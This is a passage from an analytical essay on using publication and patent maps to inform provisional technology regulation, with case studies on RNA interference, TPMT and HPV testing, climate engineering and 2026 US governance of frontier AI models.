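The patent evidence is much thinner. Rotolo and colleagues found only 11 granted patents for 1998–2001, too few for a statistical map. They counted a patent as highly cited if it was in the top 25% by citations. Bornmann and Leydesdorff set a minimum for articles of five expected highly cited documents per city. Applied to patents, that minimum would require 20 in a single city, more than the total found. An official could have read all 11, but the gap is awkward because it falls in the early years, when, according to Collingridge, control is still easy.

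On the map for 2002–2011, the area around Denver had the most highly cited patents, mainly for chemicals that laboratories use to silence genes. Newer centres near New York and Philadelphia worked on therapies. The map shows no centres in Europe or Asia, but the researchers searched only the US patent office's records, which probably favours American inventors.

They also saw patenting decline in 2010 and 2011, and suggested that this might reflect Roche's and Pfizer's decisions to close their RNA interference units. The decline may not be real. Applications hardly fell between 2009 and 2010, from 767 to 761. They dropped to 410 in 2011, but the researchers collected their data in January 2013, when many applications from the second half of 2011 were not yet public. Granted patents fell in both years, but examiners often take several years to grant a patent, so the most recent years always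 look low.

### How the definition changed the picture

The field looked mature if analysts counted only articles on small interfering RNAs, which scientists insert into cells, and booming if they also counted articles on microRNAs, which cells make themselves. The narrow count, which Rotolo and colleagues used for their maps, barely rose, from 1,002 articles in 2007 to 1,029 in 2010. The broad count kept growing because researchers had found that microRNAs play a major role in gene regulation and might serve as markers of disease.

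A health ministry that saw only the narrow count in 2012 might have concluded that the technology was mature, or that it had disappointed its backers. The ministry might then have moved research money elsewhere, or decided that it knew enough to write lasting rules. With the broad count, it would probably have concluded that the field was young and that its rules should stay provisional.

The definitions also raise different regulatory problems. Inserted molecules are potential drugs, so the main questions are whether they reach the right cells and what else they do there. A microRNA that indicates cancer would be used in a diagnostic test, and a regulator would mostly want to know how often the test is wrong. Rotolo and colleagues had good reasons for separating the two, but an official who sees a single curve labelled "RNA interference" may not realise that it depends on how they defined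 the term.

Even on the narrow definition, the word "mature" would have misled a drug regulator. Researchers were struggling to deliver the molecules to the right place in the body, which may be why the number of articles levelled off. The US Food and Drug Administration did not approve the first drug based on RNA interference, patisiran, until 2018. Lyall and Tait's advice about when to make rules firmer depends on how close products are to the market, and the number of articles is a poor guide to that.

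### TPMT testing

Doctors prescribe thiopurine drugs such as azathioprine for leukaemia and for autoimmune diseases such as lupus. The enzyme TPMT breaks these drugs down in the body. In people with certain mutations in the TPMT gene, the drugs can build up to toxic levels, but doctors can test for this risk before treatment.

Research on TPMT stayed within a small part of the subject maps, and its collaboration network was much more fragmented than the one for HPV testing:

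| Technology and period | Articles | Organisations | Links between them | Organisations in the largest connected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV testing, 2002–2006 | 381 | 471 | 980 | 239 (51%) |
| HPV testing, 2007–2011 | 673 | 816 | 2,075 | 504 (62%) |
| TPMT testing, 2002–2006 | 200 | 200 | 203 | 15 (8%) |
| TPMT testing, 2007–2011 | 151 | 232 | 413 | 82 (35%) |

The TPMT network grew around two partnerships, one between the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and the University of Sheffield, and the other between St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis and the University of Tennessee. In the last period, the groups around these partnerships merged into one that also included Manchester and Stanford universities and a German research institute.

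A few large collaborations could have produced this merger without much change in how the other organisations worked. The number of articles fell by a quarter while the number of links doubled, so the typical article probably involved more organisations. About two-thirds of the organisations were still outside the largest group.

The subject map was also easy to misread. Gastroenterology and dermatology had about equal numbers of articles in 1992–1996, but the number then fell in dermatology and kept growing in gastroenterology. In 2013 the researchers took this as a sign that the two specialties disagreed about the test. When they later read the titles and abstracts, they found that dermatologists had broadly accepted it. The arguments were among rheumatologists and especially gastroenterologists, who wrote strongly worded articles and replied to one another. Dermatologists apparently published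 less because they had less to argue about. An official could have mistaken the decline for evidence that dermatologists had rejected the test.

The maps of HPV and TPMT testing are also hard to compare because the searches behind them differed. An article counted as HPV testing only if its title included a word such as "test", "detect" or "screen". For TPMT, the researchers searched only for the name of the enzyme, so the maps of "TPMT testing" also include articles about the enzyme that have little to do with testing.

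### HPV testing

American doctors have screened women for cervical cancer since the middle of the twentieth century with the Pap smear, in which a specialist examines cells from the cervix under a microscope. Screening has probably prevented a great many deaths, but estimates of how often the smear misses disease range from 15% to 50%. In 1983 Harald zur Hausen's team in Germany cloned a type of human papillomavirus (HPV) that they linked to the cancer. Companies soon began developing tests for the virus itself.

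The maps show early collaboration between the United States and Germany, followed by work in many more countries. As articles moved towards public health, researchers were debating whether the new test should supplement or replace the Pap smear. In 2007–2011 the articles focused on techniques and equipment, which Rotolo and colleagues thought might reflect competition between tests. Three of Digene's rivals won American approval between 2009 and 2011, which supports this interpretation.

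The maps did less to explain why cities such as São Paulo and Buenos Aires became centres of highly cited research. In 2013 the researchers said that collaboration had given developing countries access to knowledge and resources. They later added that researchers in rich countries may have needed something in return, such as patients to study, but a link on the map looks the same in either case.

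### How Digene helped shape the rules it had to follow

In *Technological accretion in diagnostics*, Hogarth, Hopkins and Rotolo use interviews, company documents, news reports and publication data to trace the history of Digene, a small company in Maryland. In 1988 a larger local firm, Bethesda Research Laboratories–Life Technologies, won the first FDA approval for an HPV test. Few doctors used the test, which was radioactive and missed many types of the virus, and there was little evidence that it helped patients. In 1990 the firm sold its diagnostics division to Digene for $3.6 million.

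Digene developed a better test, Hybrid Capture, and patented it in 1992. It also designed its own equipment to avoid depending on a competitor's. The test's first version detected ten high-risk types of HPV, and Digene owned or exclusively licensed the American diagnostic patents on five of them. A rival would therefore have had trouble selling an equally broad test, however good its technology.

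The rivals also chose to wait. Cetus, which had invented a widely used method of copying DNA, had its own way of detecting HPV. A former employee recalled the general view there as "we'll let Hybrid Capture spend the money to develop the market". Roche bought the Cetus technology in 1991 and concentrated on HIV. This resembles the waiting games in nanotechnology, except that one firm was willing to go first.

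Digene spent an estimated $20–30 million on clinical studies of HPV testing in the 1990s, an unusually large amount for a diagnostics company. By the early 2000s, it reported having taken part in studies of about 90,000 women. Its most frequent partners included the National Cancer Institute (the government's main funder of cancer research), Johns Hopkins University, and Kaiser Permanente (a large healthcare provider). When the National Cancer Institute ran a $21 million trial of ways to follow up ambiguous Pap smears, Digene supplied the test kits for free.

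The FDA approved the second version of Hybrid Capture for this follow-up role in 1999. In 2001 the American Society for Colposcopy and Cervical Pathology made HPV testing the preferred option in its guidelines, largely because of the trial. Seven of the 41 people in the working groups, including the lead author, disclosed links with Digene, such as study grants or consultancy work. An accompanying editorial by Mark Stoler, who had taken part in the trial, argued that Digene's test was now the de facto standard because all the evidence came from studies that had used it.

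The company then promoted wider use by sending sales staff directly to doctors and advertising to women with the slogan "You're not failing your Pap test, but it might be failing you". It also funded Women in Government, an organisation that campaigned among state policymakers for access to the test. By 2006 six states required insurers to cover HPV testing. It is unclear from the history how much the campaign contributed to these requirements.

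Regulation limited what Digene could sell and also protected it. Digene had to win a separate approval in 2003 before it could market its HPV test for routine screening alongside the Pap smear. But in 2004 the FDA told Roche and Ventana that the HPV products they were selling to laboratories needed approval too. Roche withdrew its products, while Ventana was allowed to continue after changing its product literature. Later guidelines favoured Digene's test, the only approved one, by warning against poorly validated tests. Digene also sued its rivals over patents. About a fifth of American laboratories in a 2006 survey still used other tests, but Digene had no approved competitor until 2009. By then the German company Qiagen had bought it for $1.6 billion.

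Digene could not set the rules alone. The Federal Trade Commission blocked its merger with the leading maker of a newer version of the Pap smear. In 2003 an independent panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, found too little evidence to recommend HPV testing. Even Mark Schiffman, one of Digene's collaborators at the National Cancer Institute, publicly urged caution when Digene's chief executive said he wanted to replace the Pap smear.

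The evidence for HPV testing also turned out to be strong. By 1999 researchers had found the virus in 99.7% of the cervical cancers in an international study, and the Task Force accepted joint testing in 2012, after four large randomised trials. In 2014 the FDA allowed doctors to use Roche's HPV test for screening without a Pap smear. *Molecular Screening for Cervical Cancer* (2025) reports that HPV tests can now replace the smear, and the American insurer Aetna's policy, *Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, covers HPV testing alone every five years for women aged 30 to 65. Digene's influence is therefore not evidence that the guidelines were medically wrong. It had more effect on which company's test doctors used and how long rivals stayed out of the market.

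### How much of this was on the map?

The co-authorship map shows Digene in a central position, connected to the National Cancer Institute and Kaiser Permanente. Digene had published 35 articles on HPV testing by 2011, while no other company had published more than nine, so an analyst who knew nothing about the field would probably have noticed Digene.

The map does not show that Digene influenced the guidelines. Rotolo and colleagues cite an earlier history for that claim, *A molecular monopoly?* by Hogarth, Hopkins and Rodriguez (2012), which drew on patents, company filings, news reports and interviews. On publications alone, Digene looks much like the University of Turku in Finland, which had 32 articles. An analyst would need other sources to learn that Digene owned the leading test, gave kits to a government trial and paid some of the people who wrote the guidelines.

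The case was also not a blind test of the method, because the researchers knew that Digene was important before they drew its network. Michael Hopkins worked on the two histories as well as the maps, and the historians had begun interviewing people in the field in 2008. A stronger test would be to ask analysts who had never heard of Digene to identify from the maps which organisations had shaped the rules.

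The publication data did help with the history. Hogarth and colleagues chose interviewees partly by looking at who had written major papers, patents and guidelines. This is probably the best use of such data, since a few days of searching can identify people who know how the decisions were made.

### Governance or its traces?

A co-authorship link shows only that people at two organisations put their names on the same article. It does not meet the earlier test for de facto governance, because it does not show whom an arrangement constrains or where its authority comes from.

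Co-authorship is not very good evidence that people worked together. Laudel, in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists and found that about half of their collaborations left no trace in formal publications. About a third were mentioned only in the acknowledgements. Ponomariov and Boardman (2016), in *What is co-authorship?*, note that people can also become authors for reasons other than collaboration, and that analysts use co-authorship as a proxy "despite knowing better".

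Citations have a similar weakness, since an article can be highly cited because researchers depend on it, admire it or dispute it. A city with many highly cited researchers may also have no influence on a regulator.

The documents with the most authority may be missing from the maps or barely visible on them. The search for HPV testing required "HPV" or the virus's full name in the title. The title of the 2001 guidelines refers only to "cervical cytological abnormalities", so the search would have missed them. Stoler's editorial has the right words in its title, but he was its only author, so it would have added no links to the network.

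Publications can still be part of governance. Digene gained much of its authority through its trials, because the guideline panels relied on published evidence and all of that evidence concerned its test. An article from one of these trials therefore shows that an alliance existed, and it also helped the alliance influence doctors. Publications are most likely to play this role in medicine, where regulators and professional bodies expect published evidence. A map of articles would probably miss much more in nanomaterials, where firms kept their dealings with customers secret.

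These maps are probably best read as showing traces of governance, though a few of those traces were also instruments of governance. An analyst can use a map to decide whom to interview and which documents to request, but has to use those interviews and documents to establish who had authority and influence.

### From de facto governance to strategic intelligence

The researchers' description of their work changed in a similar direction. In the 2013 paper they said mapping could reveal de facto governance and so support the design of tentative governance. In *Scientometric mapping as a strategic intelligence tool*, a 2014 working paper, Rotolo, Rafols and colleagues instead asked how maps could serve as strategic intelligence, meaning evidence and analysis that inform decisions about technology. They stressed the need to check findings against one another because any single mapping technique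 has limitations.

The journal version appeared in print in January 2017 with the same three cases. Rotolo and colleagues mention neither de facto nor tentative governance in its abstract. They present the maps as a possible platform for "distributed" strategic intelligence, in which analysts and decision-makers in different places can compare their results. They also say an analyst needs some qualitative knowledge of a technology to interpret its map.

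They do not explain the change, which may partly reflect the move to an information science journal. The 2013 paper was already cautious in places and stated that the maps "do not provide answers". But the new framing suits the evidence better. Showing that a map reveals governance requires claims about power and authority that publications and patents could not establish in any of the three cases. The claim that a map helps someone make a decision is more modest, and researchers could test it by comparing decisions made with and without the maps. Rotolo and colleagues did not run such a test.

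## How can maps inform rules that stay open to revision?

Rotolo and colleagues eventually presented their maps as strategic intelligence, a term that a European network of innovation researchers, including Arie Rip, was already using in the 1990s. The network's final report, *Improving Distributed Intelligence in Complex Innovation Systems* (Kuhlmann, Boekholt and colleagues, 1999), concentrated on three ways of producing such intelligence. Evaluation examines what a policy achieved, foresight explores possible futures, and technology assessment studies how a technology may affect society.

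Governments were commissioning separate studies of similar problems and making little use of one another's results. The network proposed "distributed intelligence", in which many bodies produce analyses for their own purposes, and others can find them, compare them and trace their sources.

The report illustrates this with a story set in 2005, six years after it was written. The head of a small company that grows replacement organs is considering a cheaper but unproven technique. A regional bureau searches a shared bank of foresight studies for her and finds that experts favour the technique. The bureau has also heard that a religious foundation in Austria has objected. Recordings of a public conference show that the foundation misunderstood the technique, and the company prepares to go ahead.

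This ending is convenient because the foundation had misunderstood the technique, and access to other people's studies can correct a misunderstanding. If the foundation had fully understood the technique and still thought it wrong, an archive would not have settled the disagreement.

Kuhlmann and colleagues wanted a decentralized system with free access to all studies done under public auspices, brokers to maintain the links between them, and enough money to keep repeating the studies. Overlay maps suit this arrangement because agencies can use the same base map, but anything that map omits is then missing for every agency that uses it.

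### What governments do now

The OECD promotes these methods among its member governments. *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance* (Robinson and Doherty, 2025) introduces policymakers to five of them: strategic foresight, technology assessment by experts, participatory technology assessment involving citizens, horizon scanning for early signs of change, and text mining of articles and patents for patterns. Text mining is the closest to overlay mapping.

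*Governance of Emerging Technologies*, by SwissCore, Switzerland's research liaison office in Brussels, summarizes the primer's advice on when to use each tool. All five are useful when officials are working out what a policy should achieve. When they are designing the policy, foresight and technology assessment are more useful, and text mining and horizon scanning have limited value. Text mining becomes especially relevant again once the policy is in force and officials have to monitor it.

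A map can probably help officials notice that a new profession has taken up a technology, and later check whether that has changed. It does not show whether they should respond with a licence, a tax or a ban. Even noticing is hard. OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, lists interpreting early signals among the main difficulties.

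### From a question to a provisional rule

The silver wound dressings can illustrate how a map might lead to a rule. All the events and numbers in this example are invented.

Twelve hospitals are using the dressings under the health ministry's three-year agreement. Water companies complain that silver is reaching their sewage works. The ministry starts by asking whether these hospitals should have to keep silver from the dressings out of waste water, because the answer could change what it does. If it asked only how the field was developing, it would get interesting maps but couldn't tell which ones mattered.

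Before seeing any results, the analyst writes down a narrow definition of the technology, which covers articles on silver dressings, and a broad one, which covers articles on silver nanoparticles in any product, including socks and paint. The analyst then maps articles from the past five years under both definitions.

| Field | Narrow map | Broad map |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 50 articles | 80 articles |
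| Microbiology | 30 | 320 |
| Environmental science | 20 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

The two maps could lead an official to different measures. The dressings look like a matter for surgeons on the narrow map, so an official using it might not restrict the hospitals. An official using the broad map, where 60% of the articles are in environmental science, might limit the hospitals' silver at once. The ministry could have ignored the difference between the maps if both had led to the same measure.

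To find out why the two maps disagree, the analyst reads a random sample of 60 of the 580 environmental articles that only the broad search found. Fifteen are relevant because they deal with silver from hospitals or its effect on sewage works. The other 45 cover other topics, such as washing socks. If the sample is typical, about 145 of the 580 are relevant, though the true number could easily be anywhere from 90 to 215. The narrow search therefore found only 20 of roughly 165 relevant environmental articles, probably because ecologists rarely put "dressing" in a title. The broad map overstated the amount of relevant research, since about three-quarters of its extra environmental articles had nothing to do with the question.

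The ministry next discusses both maps with nurses, patients, sewage workers, ecologists and manufacturers. The nurses explain that the hospitals burn used dressings. Most of the silver reaches the drains when patients who have gone home rinse their dressings in the shower. Neither map could have shown this, because nobody had published it.

The ministry then adopts a provisional rule. Hospitals must give patients waterproof covers and collect their used dressings, and sewage works must measure silver every month. The rule lapses after three years unless the ministry renews it. A review would start earlier if silver stayed above an agreed level at any sewage works for two months, or if 16 new environmental articles on the dressings appeared within two years, which is twice the present rate of four a year. Reaching the article threshold would not itself change the rule, because more articles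 do not necessarily mean more harm.

Triggers based on small numbers can go off by chance. If articles keep appearing independently at an average of four a year, there is about a 5% chance of eight or more in any one year, but less than a 1% chance of 16 or more in two years. The two-year count produces fewer false alarms but responds more slowly.

A stated trigger also helps the next map reach officials when they can use it. Kuhlmann and colleagues describe policymaking as a series of loops with "stopping points" where people can act. Many analyses probably have no effect simply because they arrive between these points.

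After two years, the analyst repeats both searches with the same definitions and base map, and the results differ again. The narrow search finds 16 new environmental articles, which triggers the review, while environmental articles on the broad map have fallen from 120 a year to 80. According to interviews, the results differ because ecologists have largely finished studying socks and paint, and several have turned to dressings. They did so because the monthly measurements gave them free data, so the ministry's own rule had caused part of the increase in the narrow search.

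Silver is far below the agreed level at ten of the twelve sewage works. At the other two, both small works that serve large hospitals, it is often just under the level. The ministry renews the rule for those two hospitals and lets it lapse for the rest. It bases this decision on the measurements and uses the maps to help work out whom to consult and when to look again.

### Has a map changed a real decision?

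The closest real case is in Québec, where PRIMA Québec, an organisation the province created to support advanced materials, mapped the firms that research these materials and turn that research into products or services. It counted about 340 firms in 2018 and 570 in 2024. According to the OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025), repeating the mapping allowed PRIMA Québec to target policies better.

This is weak evidence. The OECD relies on PRIMA Québec's own account and does not name any measure that the organisation adopted, dropped or changed because of the map. Some of the increase in firms may also come from more thorough counting. This was also a map of an industry, which is different from projecting articles and patents onto a base map.

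Germany's research ministry has a tool with more similar data, the Technology Monitoring Dashboard, which shows publications, patents, start-ups and venture capital for more than 90 technologies. The OECD describes what the dashboard contains but does not mention any decision it influenced. Japanese policymakers referred to the results of a national foresight survey, which included horizon scanning, when they drew up the country's sixth basic plan for science and technology. They may have done so because the results supported what they already intended.

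The evidence is better for strategic intelligence in general. Britain's foresight programme, which began in 1993, used expert panels, workshops and a large survey to identify research priorities. Kuhlmann and colleagues report that the government then set up a fund for those priorities. The fund supported 24 joint projects between universities and industry, with 50 million ecus of public money (the ecu preceded the euro) and 93 million from private sources. It probably could not have existed in that form without the programme.

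The programme's wider influence is much less clear. By an official estimate, 54% of spending by Britain's research councils matched the programme's priorities. But these were fairly broad, so much of the research would have matched them anyway. The report itself warns that attribution is difficult.

None of these cases involves an overlay map that led to a rule, so the link from overlay maps to revisable rules has been proposed but not demonstrated. A government could begin testing it cheaply by asking officials to write down what they intend to do before and after they see a map.

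### How expert reports helped to create a field

In the silver example, the ministry's rule changed the research its maps were measuring. Expert reports can also change the field they describe, and climate engineering may be a real case. Climate engineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's natural systems to counter climate change, such as spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Most scholars who write about its governance describe it as largely ungoverned, because it has few formal rules. Gupta and Möller (2018) argue in *De facto governance* that the field is already governed, partly by the expert reports about it.

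They use "de facto governance" more narrowly than Rip's broad definition of governance would suggest. They mean steering that nobody acknowledges as steering, which excludes both laws and deliberate private rules. This is of some concern because influence that nobody recognises as governance also escapes political oversight.

Gupta and Möller examine two reports: *Geoengineering the Climate*, published by Britain's Royal Society in 2009, and *Climate Intervention: Reflecting Sunlight to Cool Earth*, published by the US National Academy of Sciences in 2015. In each, they identify one important way the scientists set the limits of the subject or divided it up. They then look at whether these choices led to normalisation, in which a topic becomes acceptable to study, and institutionalisation, in which it acquires its own programmes, funding and research community.

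The Royal Society's report divided climate engineering into techniques that remove carbon dioxide from the air and techniques that reflect sunlight. Gupta and Möller argue that by defining what there was to govern, the report influenced which research seemed legitimate and what later rules would be about. The division might, for example, let a funder support carbon removal without seeming to endorse reflecting sunlight.

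Gupta and Möller call their analysis illustrative and do not claim a simple chain of cause and effect. Their caution is justified. In *The Emergent Politics of Geoengineering*, the thesis that reprints the article, Möller (2019) notes that the scientist David Keith and a colleague had already made the same division in 1992. Keith later co-wrote the Royal Society report. The report therefore gave authority to an existing category.

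The National Academy had also discussed many of the same interventions in a 1992 report, yet scientists still treated the subject as taboo until the mid-2000s. This suggests that an eminent author is not enough to get a report heeded. The later reports appeared when more people were ready to listen. The comparison is imperfect because the 1992 report was about climate policy in general, but the response to it resembles the silence that followed Munich Re's early warning about nanotechnology.

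The categories kept changing after the two reports. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, treated both groups of techniques as geoengineering. Its 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming avoided that term. It listed carbon removal alongside cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, and put reflecting sunlight under "remedial measures". Möller says the techniques were more or less the same, but that the new categories made many of them seem much more acceptable. A researcher who worked on one carbon removal method told her that their community had worked hard to establish that the method was not geoengineering.

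### Opening up and closing down

Andy Stirling distinguishes analysis that closes down a choice, by giving decision-makers a single recommendation, from analysis that opens it up. The second kind gives them several defensible options and explains the assumptions under which each would be best.

This distinction differs from the one between experts and the public. Organisers can ask a citizens' panel for a single verdict, and an expert can run a mathematical model under ten sets of assumptions and publish all ten results.

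An analyst can use the same map of RNA interference to close down the question, by reporting only the narrow count, or to open it up, by reporting the broad count as well. Rotolo and colleagues favour the second approach. They call their maps "just heuristic pictures of shapes yet in the making" and advise people who do not yet understand a technology to look at it from several perspectives.

A regulator eventually has to close down a question and choose, but it is a problem if an analyst makes the choice earlier, through a technical decision that nobody else notices. In the silver example, the ministry closed down the question when it adopted a rule, and people could hold the minister responsible. If the analyst had given the ministry only the narrow map, the analyst's choice of search terms might have settled the question, and nobody would have had to defend that choice.

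A change that opens up one question can close down another. Fuchs, who studied debates on brain enhancement, synthetic biology and computer models of nanomaterial risk, treats opening up and closing down as interrelated. In climate engineering, too, the new categories probably made it easier to discuss carbon removal in climate policy. But Keith had worried in 2000 that separating carbon removal from more objectionable techniques would lead people to accept it without a proper ethical debate, and Möller thinks the separation has returned.

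### What happens when money follows the map

People have reason to change their behaviour once an indicator affects their funding. In the 1990s the Australian government began to distribute some university funding by number of publications, with little regard to their quality. The analyst Linda Butler found that the country's output then rose, most of all in less influential journals. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues re-examined the case in 2017 and found that the average influence of Australian research had improved over the period. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the policy harmed quality, but it quite plausibly encouraged people to publish more.

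A map that guides funding could also encourage researchers to relabel their work, as happened with "nanotechnology". For example, a microbiologist who studies silver can easily add the word "dressing" to a title. The official estimate for Britain's research councils may include some relabelled work, because researchers and officials had good reason to describe existing work as matching the foresight priorities.

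When a map guides funding, later maps can also appear to confirm it. Suppose two treatments are equally promising, but by chance one has 55 articles and the other 45. An agency gives all its new money, enough for 50 more articles, to the leader. The next map of all articles to date shows 105 against 45. Officials may conclude that they backed the right treatment, but the gap grew only because they funded more articles about it.

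Analysts could guard against this by marking which articles the agency funded and checking whether the rest of the research moved in the same direction. This would not remove the problem entirely, because researchers without a grant may also follow a topic that an agency has made fashionable.

### What the remedies cost

Using several maps is probably the most useful safeguard, but officials could still pick the one they like best, so the analyst should fix the definitions in advance and publish all the results. Two maps from different kinds of data may reveal more than five based on the same journal categories, because those five share the same mistakes.

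Publishing the definitions lets other people check them, but researchers also learn which words will get their work counted. This matters little if officials use the map to decide whom to interview, but much more if they use it to determine funding. It would be safer not to use the same map for both.

People should also be able to challenge the categories. Maps that use a new definition can't be compared with earlier ones, so analysts can produce the old and new versions side by side for a few years. Officials should not change the definition behind a review trigger while the rule is in force unless they publish what the old definition would have shown.

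Interviews can reveal people whom the data miss. Möller drew networks of climate engineering researchers and also interviewed people in the field. Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations official, was not central in her networks, yet government officials from several countries said he had introduced them to the subject. Möller might not have learned this if she had interviewed only people at the centre of the network. Interviewees have their own interests, so analysts also need to speak to people who disagree with them.

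Repeating a search is cheap once the analyst has written the definition, especially with open databases. Reading samples, interviewing people and paying patients or nurses for their time cost more, and a ministry short of money will probably cut these first. The ministry should set aside money for this work when it adopts the rule. If the mapping budget runs out before the review date, officials will have to rely on whatever the manufacturers and their opponents send in.

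It also matters who does the mapping. An agency whose job is to promote a technology has more reason to count new firms than complaints about waste. A statistics office or national audit body might be a better choice, though its staff would need help from people who know the technology. Manufacturers could fund the mapping through a levy, since they benefit from being allowed to sell the product, but they should not choose the analyst or the definitions.

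Outsiders can challenge a map only if they can see it. Germany built its dashboard for use inside the federal government. This may help officials discuss early findings frankly, but it prevents a university or campaign group from pointing out an error. Anyone affected by a rule should at least be able to get the search terms and the list of documents behind it, and to propose a different definition. The ministry would then run the alternative search and publish the result before its review. A fixed period for challenges, perhaps three months, would make it harder for a company to delay a decision with repeated objections.

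People who do not appear on the map must also have the right to challenge it. In the silver example, the sewage workers had published nothing, and a ministry that relied on the narrow map might never have consulted them. They would be unlikely to know how to criticise a literature search. The ministry could pay an independent analyst to help such groups, and could accept objections in ordinary words, such as "the map leaves out what happens after patients go home".

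## What do these concepts show about the governance of AI?

Scholars have applied tentative governance to AI only briefly. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) cites Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad and recommends tentative governance when uncertainty is particularly high, so that officials can try measures and quickly revise any that prove counterproductive. The paper treats tentative governance as one part of adaptive governance, whereas Lyall and Tait want adaptive governance to replace it as products approach the market. Their sequence fits general-purpose AI badly, because a model can reach hundreds of millions of people while its developers are still learning what it can do.

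Other papers give similar advice without using the term. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) proposes that regulators treat a new rule as provisional and judge it by its effects on the whole system, not by whether companies followed the procedures. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) favours policy that adapts to experience over policy built on a supposedly inevitable future. Both argue for revisable rules, but neither tests whether such rules work better.

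Commentators on American AI policy often use the phrase "de facto", but they mean "in effect", not Rip's concept. Applying his concept to the events of 2026 is therefore new, and these commentators might not accept it.

### How a voluntary scheme came to work like licensing

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities that could also help hackers. Officials then drafted an order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a May draft gave the government 90 days to examine these models, and President Trump put off signing it after industry objected. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

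Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. One clause rules out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. According to an analysis by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the president could not lawfully have required licences without a statute anyway.

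Ten days later, the government used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models from every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

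On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. The government had never before made such a request ahead of an American model's release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes the resulting preview for about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI objected to this arrangement as a long-term default but thought cooperating was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic announced in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that the Commerce Department had lifted the export controls. In early July, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

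Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and influences the release date. The Center leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

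The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models (those their developers keep control of) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that one campaign group has sued for information about the framework.

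This arrangement meets the earlier test for de facto governance. It constrains the developers of the strongest closed models, and its authority comes from powers that the government has used once and could use again. Rip would call this the shadow of hierarchy. The legal basis may be weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export rules are a strained fit for AI models, partly because the administration had rescinded a rule that would have created a category for them. But Anthropic complied the same day and the controls ended 18 days later, which left little time for a court to examine them. A company with a product to sell may comply with a legally doubtful order because fighting it in court would cost more.

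It is less clear that anybody intended to create a licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of its models. This is probably at most part of the explanation, given the request to OpenAI two weeks later. Fear of similar treatment does not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation either, because the company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. The Commerce Department had also signed testing agreements with three other developers in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

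Officials probably improvised, and companies drew their own conclusions from how the government treated their rivals. But "no actor responsible" describes only how the system began. The White House has since heard critics describe the system they think it created, and it could publish, replace or end the framework.

### Auditors, evaluators and downloaded models

Companies have also made public promises. On 29 September six of them signed an accord with President Trump, who called it "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical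 controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Many developers also have their own safety frameworks, which specify tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs before release. These frameworks can affect which models companies release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of the company's standards in safety tests. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, which gives the promises in them some legal force.

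Some outside evaluators now work inside the laboratories. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, under which it can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can embarrass a company but cannot stop a release, and they depend on the company for access. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

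Other companies influence AI through what they install. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers (weights) that determine how it works. In November, The Record reported on a study by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The study found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

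| Arrangement | Whom it constrains | What people intended | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June order and export controls | Developers of the strongest closed models | To find and contain dangerous hacking abilities; the order disclaims licensing | Export powers, and companies' need for good relations with officials |
| The White House accord | The six signatories | To show that companies control their models | A public promise to the president |
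| Company safety frameworks | The company's own managers and engineers | To stop a release that lacks adequate safeguards | Executives and boards, and in California the law |
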